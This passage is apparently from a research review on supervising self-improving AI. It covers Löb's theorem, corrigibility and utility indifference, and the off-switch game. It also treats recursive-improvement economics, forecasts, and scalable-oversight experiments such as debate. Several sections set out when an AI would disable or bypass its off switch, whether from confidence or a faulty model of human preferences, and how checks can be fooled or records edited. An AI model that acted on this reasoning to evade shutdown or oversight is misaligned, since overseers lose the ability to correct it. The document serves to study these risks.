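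Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a developer can avoid the theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would limit self-improvement. A developer could also require the system to attach a proof of safety to each change. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program could do the checking. Complexity results on debate between AI systems rely on a similar asymmetry. The system would lose any safe improvement whose proof was too long or too hard to find. This suits a weak supervisor because the stronger system does the difficult part, but it again requires a definition of safety that people can write down.

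Checking also takes time. If a new version starts work before its check is finished, it runs uncertified until the check ends, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that the only way to prevent this is to make it wait. Suppose a check takes three days and each version needs two days to build the next. Without a pause, each version will finish building its successor before its own safety check is done.

Tests are quicker than proofs, but a system can pass every test and still be unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any checker that examines a finite set of inputs fixed in advance, there is a series of programs that all pass by giving acceptable answers to the tested inputs but give unacceptable answers to all others. The construction uses the list of tests, so testers can defend against it by choosing inputs at random and keeping them secret.

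Random testing gives probabilities instead of certainty. If a system misbehaves on one input in 10,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests and about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000. These figures hold only if the tests resemble the situations the system will meet later.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a chain of AIs, each supervising the one below it. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will have blind spots, but one strong enough to avoid them would also be a general, self-modifying AI, so its own continued reliability would be undecidable. Each added supervisor has the same problem, so the one at the top remains uncertified.

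This argument assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor must be able to represent whatever the supervised system might do, but this does not require the supervisor to keep changing. A company could freeze a supervisor and study it at length, although a frozen supervisor might fall behind the systems it watches. A supervisor can also be far weaker than the system it checks, as the proof checker described above is. Even so, a tower of AI supervisors cannot certify itself, so people need some independent reason to trust part of it. Adding supervisors could still reduce the chance of missing a fault, if they do not all make the same mistakes.

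### Trusting a successor that uses the same proofs

An AI that approves its successor cannot foresee exactly what the successor will do. MIRI's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, therefore examines how the AI could reason about the successor in general terms. Formal proof seems well suited to this, because the AI might prove that all of its successor's actions will be safe without listing them.

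Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, examined agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. The most direct way of building such an agent runs into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that never leads to a contradiction, and let it be strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □*P* for the statement "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is:

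If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

The formula □*P* → *P* means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. Löb's theorem shows that *T* can prove this formula only when it can also prove *P*. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. For example, if *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

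A hypothetical parent agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a more capable child that follows the same rule.

1. The parent knows that the child will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
2. Before building the child, the parent must prove that whatever the child does will be safe.
3. It therefore needs to know, for every action the child might take, that if *T* proves the action safe, then it is safe.
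4. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only for actions that *T* already proves safe.
5. The parent cannot go through those actions one by one, because it cannot foresee what a more capable child will consider.

So the parent cannot approve the child, although the child follows exactly the rule that the parent follows.

One remedy is to give the parent an extra axiom stating that *T*'s proofs are correct, so that it can trust a child that uses *T* alone. But the child lacks the extra axiom, so it can trust only a grandchild with a still weaker system. A parent that began with ten such axioms, each stating that the proofs of the system below it are correct, could start a chain of ten successors, each able to prove less than the one before. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to make each successor stronger. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but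 they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

It is unclear how much this obstacle matters in practice. MIRI concedes in its report that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but treats proof as the best formal model then available. Today's AI systems evaluate code changes using tests and learned judgement. Löb's theorem also doesn't prevent people from trusting *T*. A mathematician can rely on arithmetic because of long experience and good arguments, without having to prove within arithmetic that it is sound. The result is most relevant to a plan in which people hand supervision to an AI and expect certainty at every later step, which even an aligned AI might be unable to provide.

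### Trust without proof

People usually trust one another without proof, and machines might do the same using probabilities. Standard probability theory is poorly suited to this because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. For instance, if it can't efficiently compute a distant digit of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to that digit being a 7.

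"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. The algorithm must set its prices so that no trader whose strategy can be computed in a reasonable time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A reasoner that kept making the same detectable mistake would break this rule, because a trader could keep betting against it.

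Garrabrant and colleagues use this one requirement to derive a kind of confidence that Löb's theorem allows. The algorithm cannot prove that *T* is consistent, and it never becomes certain that proofs of every length are free of contradictions. But if *T* is consistent, the algorithm learns to give a probability close to 1 that no contradiction will turn up in proofs up to some enormous length. It can learn to trust a stronger formal system in the same way, and it learns to distrust inconsistent systems, often long before anyone could find the contradiction.

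The algorithm treats halting in a similar way. Given an easily generated series of programs that all finish, it learns to expect them to finish, however long they run. It also learns not to expect programs that run forever to finish within any computable time limit, even if *T* cannot prove that they run forever. Supervisors may therefore have well-founded expectations about a system even when undecidability prevents them from certifying it.

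*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that such a reasoner trusts its continuing reasoning to give accurate results. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 80 per cent, then under that supposition it already gives the statement a probability of about 80 per cent or more.

This is progress on the successor problem, but a supervisor could not use it yet. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses computing resources inefficiently, it does not choose actions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that might be. A company preparing a first deployment needs to know about a specific model at a specific time. The self-trust result also concerns the same algorithm after more thinking, whereas a newly trained successor may reason quite differently.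 A successor with accurate beliefs could also still have harmful goals.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) extend the work on tiling to agents that make decisions under uncertainty. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. Their agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability, and choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent does not strictly prefer to modify its later self. In the most developed version of the result, the agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do.

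The paper acknowledges that its assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one future choice and cannot set off further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which the paper compares to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. Training a new model changes many choices at once, so the theorem does not yet apply to the way companies build successors.

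Even if the assumptions held, the conclusion would be limited. An agent with no strict preference for a modification may still make one that it considers equally good. This kind of trust also does not imply alignment, because an agent with harmful goals would have good reason to trust a successor that shared them, and might object if people tried to change those goals. Demski and colleagues therefore describe corrigibility as the AI trusting people enough to let them act, even when they are about to modify it or shut it down.

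### Making a system indifferent to shutdown

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, considers a method called utility indifference, which adjusts what an AI values so that it no longer has a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for finishing its task and 0 if it is shut down, and there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Its expected score is 70 if it leaves the button alone and 100 if it disables it. Its designers could award it 100 points whenever a person shuts it down. Its expected score would then be 100 whether or not it disabled the button, so it would gain nothing by interfering.

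The compensation has to be exactly right. With an award of 90 points the AI would still prefer to disable the button, and with 110 it would try to get someone to press it. With the correct amount, the AI is also indifferent to whether the button works, so it would leave a broken button unrepaired if repairing it meant losing 1 point. It would also have no reason to give its successor a button, which is a serious defect in a system that builds successors. Yudkowsky counts MIRI's attempts to find a formal design without such faults as a failure.

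*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work best. In the paper's example, a robot can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, the more valuable task. When it rains, a person has to stop the robot and take it indoors. The robot may learn from these interruptions that working outside brings little reward, and start staying inside even on dry days.

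Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns. A method called Q-learning already has this property because it estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever happens in practice. A forced stop therefore does not lower the estimated value of the action that came before it. Another standard method, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, and needs a small change to qualify. These proofs concern particular learning methods and very long periods of experience. They show how to train a system without accidentally teaching it to avoid interruptions, but a superintelligence could work out from general knowledge that shutdown would interfere with its plans.

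### The off-switch game

An AI would have a reason to keep its off switch if it regarded the switch as a source of information. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a machine that wants to do what a person prefers but is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or defer, by proposing the action and letting the person permit it or switch the machine off.

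Suppose that the machine gives a probability of 0.6 that an action is worth +10 to the person and 0.4 that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

and switching itself off is worth 0. A person who always knows what they want would permit the good action and block the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is clearly best. Under the same assumption about the person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the machine never gains by disabling the switch. If the person presses it, the machine has learned that the action was a bad one.

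People make mistakes, however. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, takes up the case of a machine that cannot always rely on the person to be rational. Suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is positive when *e* is below about 0.43. A supervisor who is only slightly better than a coin toss does not meet that standard, so the machine would do better to switch itself off than to ask.

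Now suppose that the machine has learned more and puts the probability of a good result at 0.95. Acting at once is worth 8.5, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Deferring is better only if *e* is below about 0.095, so the person must be right more than nine times in ten. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if the person's error rate is below |
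|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |

A supervisor who errs 5 per cent of the time would keep control of the machine in the third row but lose control of the one in the fourth. The machine defers because it expects to learn from the person, and the more it already knows, the less it expects to learn. A superintelligence would probably be confident about many more of its actions, and its human supervisors would probably make more mistakes because its plans would be harder to understand. Both changes make deference less likely.

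This can happen even if the person is rational. Suppose the machine has evidence that the action in the first row is certainly good, but the person cannot see or assess that evidence. A careful person would block the action, because its expected value is −2 under the original probabilities. The machine would get 10 by acting and 0 by deferring. It could try to explain, but a misaligned machine would also offer a convincing explanation, so the person would have good reason not to accept it.

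The off switch matters most when the machine's probabilities are wrong. If they are accurate, the person gains on average even when the machine bypasses them, because the machine in this game is trying to give the person what they want and overrules them only when it expects to do better by the person's own standards.

### When the machine's model of people is wrong

Ryan Carey raised this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), a paper about machines that learn what people want by interacting with them. Carey constructed cases in which a programmer's error in describing the possible human preferences removes the machine's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The machine can learn from a command to stop only if its model lets it interpret the command correctly, but people want an off switch partly to protect against errors in that model.

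For example, with the numbers above, suppose that the true probability of a good result is 0.6, but a faulty model of human preferences leads the machine to put it at 0.95. The person errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates an expected value of 8.45 for deferring and 8.5 for acting, so it bypasses the switch. The true expected values are 4.6 for deferring and −2 for acting, so a machine with an accurate model would have deferred.

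*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines what a machine needs to defer to imperfect people. In its model, a person communicates a preference, and the machine uses it to estimate what the person values. The machine never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, the machine can defer only if it is uncertain about those values. The paper therefore recommends against building AI on models that fail to represent their own uncertainty.

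This is good advice, but it only partly answers Carey. Uncertainty is necessary for deference in that game, but the table shows that it may not be sufficient. If every description of human preferences that a machine considers leaves out something people care about, the machine may divide its probability sensibly among them and still be far too confident in a bad plan. The 2025 paper also assumes that both players know the machine's starting probabilities, which it describes as unlikely in practice, and it leaves repeated interactions for future work.

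Carey suggested that designers aim for a system that shuts down as long as one small, verified part works, even if its model of human preferences is partly wrong. Verification is most plausible for small components with precise specifications, and "stop when this signal arrives" is much easier to specify than "do no harm". But Carey found difficulties with simple versions of this idea, and in practice a stop signal might not reach every copy of a system. If the system improves itself, people would also have to make sure that each successor had the component, and that the rest of the successor had no reason to work around it.

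## Models and forecasts of how fast the loop could run

People would have only the time between one successor and the next to check each successor's shutdown component. Economists have adapted models of economic growth to estimate how quickly AI systems could improve one another, and forecasters have estimated when AI systems could do this without people. Both kinds of estimate depend on figures that AI companies mostly keep private.

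### When one gain makes the next one larger

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why a machine that can design better machines might not lead to an intelligence explosion, which Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which speeds up the next improvement. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows it down.

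In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weigh these two effects with a number called the returns to software research, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose AI already does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of total research then takes twice as much work as the one before. If *r* is above 1, better software has more than doubled the AI workforce since the previous doubling, so the next one takes less time and progress accelerates. Doublings take longer and longer if *r* is below 1, because the workforce less than doubles each time.

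The table shows how many months each doubling of software efficiency would take if the first took a year and extra AI researchers never duplicated one another's work.

| Returns to research, *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 3 |

With *r* at 2, a six-month safety review would take up half of the first doubling of software efficiency. If the review began at the start of the fifth doubling, efficiency would double twice before the reviewers finished. With *r* at 1.2, they would finish before the fifth doubling was complete.

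Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of them. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden) gives 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Data on language models yield 1.89, and data on chess programs yield 0.83. Davidson and Houlden also consider how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which matters to supervisors as much as speed does because it affects how large the capability gap could become.

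Tadepalli objects that the usual model treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

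Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on one input, the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

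Tadepalli's capability estimate looks comfortable but relies on a bold assumption about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On Tadepalli's assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives reasons to doubt this. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software work, which AI does best, and coding is a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do. By METR's rule of thumb, a model fails about a third of the tasks at its 50 per cent horizon however often it tries. If people's remaining work consists largely of such tasks, a longer horizon will automate less of it than Tadepalli assumes.

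Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. But 9 per cent is an average, and the effect grew over the period, so the latest point may have added much more than the first.

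Even a real acceleration could be brief. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process until another part, which it cannot improve, accounts for most of the cost. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. A supervisor in the middle of one could not easily tell it from the start of an explosion, and would have to decide whether to slow down before knowing which it was.

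### Whether a shortage of compute would slow the loop

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. If ten times as many of them share the same chips, each can run only a tenth as many experiments. Chan and colleagues cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025), among others, for this compute-bottleneck objection.

The strength of the compute bottleneck objection depends on whether research labor can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing better or smaller experiments, and an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually limits research, however many AI researchers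 there are. An explosion would then require each advance to make the next proportional gain easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute as prices changed. Their first method counted raw computing power and gave 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Their second counted experiments close to the size of the latest models, which become more expensive as models grow, and gave a result indistinguishable from zero, which would not. They also had to assume that every company's research compute stayed at a third of its training compute, because they had only one figure, for OpenAI in 2024. If that share changed over time, both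 estimates could be wrong.

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so its 49 per cent figure does not account for this objection. A bottleneck would help supervisors by slowing the loop even at a company that wanted to go faster, but they could not count on it to last. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This loop runs more slowly than the software loop, but it relieves the chip shortage that was holding the software back.

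### The price of a human check

People can also be the bottleneck, and supervision deliberately makes them one. The computer architect Gene Amdahl observed in 1967 that speeding up part of a process helps only until the remaining part takes most of the time. Let *h* be the share of a development cycle that goes on human checks, and suppose that AI makes everything else run *s* times faster. The whole cycle then speeds up by

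1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If checks take a tenth of the cycle and the rest runs 50 times faster, the whole cycle runs about 8.5 times faster, and the limit is 10 times however fast the AI becomes.

Suppose the original cycle took 100 days, including 10 days of checks. The other 90 days of work now take 1.8 days, and the company is deciding how much checking to keep.

| Days of human checks | Days for everything else | Length of the cycle in days | Speedup |
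|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 14.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 35.7 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 55.6 |

Before automation, halving the checks would have shortened the cycle by 5 per cent, and few managers would have thought the risk worthwhile. After automation, it shortens the cycle by 42 per cent. The checks are as quick and useful as before, but they now take up 85 per cent of the cycle, so anyone looking for a faster schedule will start with them. A company that keeps all 10 days of checks while a competitor keeps one will complete fewer than a quarter as many cycles.

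Shortening the cycle from 100 days to 11.8 also increases the reviewers' workload, from about 37 days a year to about 309. Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to review, and warn that time pressure can make reviewers careless. The checks may therefore become less thorough even if nobody officially shortens them.

AI could speed up the checks too. If it cut them from 10 days to 2, the cycle would take 3.8 days and the speedup would be about 26-fold. But the company would then be relying on AI to do most of the supervising. The company could also start the next cycle while people were still checking the last one. This would avoid the delay, but it would let a model that nobody has approved start building its successor.

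Bottlenecks also affect how to read reports about AI-written code. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Instant coding would let the researcher spend the whole day on the other work, which would only double the number of projects and the amount of code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The other work therefore cannot have been such a strict bottleneck, unless AI sped it up too or much of the new code is wordy or barely useful.

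A more flexible model lets extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. If code and other work contribute equally and the other work stays constant, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Supervisors would then have eight times as much code to review for less than three times the progress.

### Faults that build up over generations

A company deciding whether to drop a check also needs to know what the check prevents. Suppose each successor has a 0.99 probability of keeping the intended goals of the model that built it. After fifty unchecked generations, the probability that the goals are intact is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If a check catches nine faults in ten, and people reject each model found faulty and try again, the chance of a fault getting through falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000 per generation. The probability of keeping the goals for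 fifty generations then rises to about 0.95.

With the cycle times above, fifty generations take 90 days without checks and 590 days with them. The checks add 500 days but reduce the risk of losing the intended goals from 39 per cent to 5 per cent. For the world, that reduction would easily justify the delay, but the company might still fear that a less careful competitor would finish first.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar calculation in *Automating AI Research* (2026). If an alignment technique starts out 99.9 per cent accurate, its accuracy falls to about 61 per cent after 500 generations. Cutting the error rate tenfold would therefore allow about ten times as many generations at the same total risk, but the risk would still grow with each generation.

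These calculations again treat each generation's errors as independent, which is probably wrong. If every developer in the chain used the same training method, and the only danger was a 1 per cent chance that the method was unsound, the risk would be 1 per cent for the whole chain, not for each generation. Dependence can also raise the risk, because a model that has lost the intended goals might build a successor with the same fault and help it through the next check. Experiments on whether successors inherit faults can at least show which kinds of dependence occur.

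The assumption that checks stay equally effective is even weaker. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of faults in a system near their own level will probably catch fewer as the capability gap widens. If their success rate fell steadily from 90 per cent at the first generation to zero at the fiftieth, the probability of keeping the goals would be about 0.76 instead of 0.95. To hold it at 0.95, checking would have to improve as fast as the systems do. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

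The number fifty is also arbitrary. A company might reach superintelligence in five large steps, and more could go wrong at each one. The risk depends on how much the system changes between checks, which a count of model releases does not measure.

### Forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In August 2025, METR published a small survey that asked whether effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would start to grow three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) gave it 8 per cent.

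In May 2026, Clark forecast a chance of 60 per cent or more that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives the figure for 2027 as 30 per cent. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark described telling a system to "make a better version of yourself" and leaving it to do the rest.

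Clark's reasons come mainly from benchmarks. On one Anthropic test, in which models make the training code for a small language model run faster, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of four times. In another test, small models that AI systems had trained to do better on benchmarks scored 25 to 28 per cent, while versions trained by human experts scored 51 per cent. Clark did not think in May that AI could yet invent radically new ideas, but argued that it might not have to, because most progress in AI comes from scaling systems up and repairing what breaks. This is better evidence that AI will automate engineering than that it will automate judgement about what to build, which is the part supervisors would most like to keep.

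The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner give up its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

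Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. The term means roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

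Lifland and colleagues checked the new date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's inputs. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work pointed to mid-2028. The runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. Most of these methods use data from one company, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version of METR's report leaves out much of the most important evidence.

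There are also reasons to expect a longer wait. In July 2026, before METR's report, Wiblin argued that automating AI research could easily involve messy, long-running tasks on which AI lags many years behind its performance in software engineering. A company that wanted to replace all its staff would also need AI that succeeds far more often than the 50 per cent rate used to define METR's time horizon, and Wiblin expects reaching that reliability to take several more doublings of the horizon. The compute bottleneck that Erdil and Barnett raise could slow progress further.

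The record gives little reason to trust any single date. The AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, at first overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. Their newer model then underestimated the pace. In August 2026, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 per cent chance to the acceleration that they inferred from METR's report in November. Because these forecasts erred in both directions within two years, a supervisor should plan for a wide range of dates.

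### What supervisors can do with a date

Supervisors can use a forecast to estimate how much time they may have, but not to judge whether their methods will work when that time is up. Those methods could fail even if AI doesn't take over its own research until 2040, while a simple, well-tested check could hold even if that happens in 2027. Long timelines help only if people use the extra years to improve their checks and institutions.

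The early dates rule out some plans, because a method that needs three more years of research will come too late for a system that arrives in 2027 unless developers wait for it. Most of the forecasts describe what happens if companies do not choose to slow down, so they are not evidence that slowing down is impossible. In the Amdahl calculation, the share of the cycle spent on checks is partly up to the companies.

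Supervisors also need to know how long their own decisions take. Axios reports that Anthropic's research institute wants to find out how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, an exercise to test decisions by company leaders, boards and governments. If a drill showed that approving a halt takes three weeks, a company with a 12-day development cycle would know that it could finish its next model before anyone had authority to stop it.

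## Experiments in which weaker overseers judge stronger systems

Nobody can test how well people will judge a superintelligence, so researchers study a smaller version of the problem using existing systems. A weak judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, has to decide whether a stronger system's answer is right. The researchers know the right answer but hide it from the judge, then use it to score the judge's decisions. They can then compare ways of helping the judge and see how the judge's accuracy changes as the capability gap widens.

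These experiments need a hidden answer, so they can only use questions that somebody can already settle, such as exam questions, mathematics problems and short programs. Supervisors will need help most with questions that have no answer key. A method that succeeds in these experiments might therefore still fail on a superintelligence, though it is unlikely to work there if it fails in the experiments.

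### Learning from an unreliable expert and a weak teacher

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest way to use a capable but unreliable model, which is to talk to it. The experiment used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier, in which the model knows more than the participants but is less reliable than experts, who judge the answers only at the end. Here an existing answer key replaced the experts. While chatting with an assistant that often made mistakes, participants answered specialised exam questions or, with a five-minute time limit, questions about a 5,000-word story.

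People using the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Only five people worked on each task. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each group who beat the model without help, because the design needs participants who know less than the model. In the long term, they want a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt without an expert to correct them, as supervisors of a first deployment would have to.

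Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human with a weak model. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong, to see whether the student would copy its teacher's mistakes or do better. Researchers score such experiments by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

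The ceiling is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also encouraged confident predictions. It did much worse when Burns and colleagues trained it as a reward model, which scores other models' answers as people would. That is discouraging, because a reward model is itself a kind of supervisor. Human mistakes may also be harder to overcome than a small model's. If people consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, a capable student can learn that preference too.

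Some later researchers have given the judge better help, most often through debate, while others have looked for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. AI agents have recently started researching such training methods too.

### How debate extends a judge's reach

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose that two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

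Suppose two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters pick out one line of argument, so the judge only has to assess where it ends, without seeing every consideration for and against each place. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues describe as an empirical question.

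"AI Safety via Debate" proved what a judge with limited computing time could settle by watching a debate. The judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its running time grows manageably as questions get longer. If it only checks a proposed answer, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If it watches a debate with perfect play, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long that takes.

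One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), which is more primes than any judge could count.

1. Alice divides the range in half and states how many primes each half contains. The judge checks that the two figures add up to her total.
2. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures must be wrong too, and Bob says which.
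3. Alice divides that half in the same way, and they continue.
4. After 100 rounds, the range contains a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

If Alice lied about the total, Bob can always force her into a final claim that the judge can see is false, but he cannot do this if she told the truth.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and Irving and colleagues say the comparison with real AI is only an analogy. They also say that debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal. In their one experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of an image to a classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with only six pixels. This worked because every pixel was genuine, and supervisors would need the same assurance about the logs and test results that AI debaters quoted. That assurance would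 be hard to get if the AI could edit those records.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

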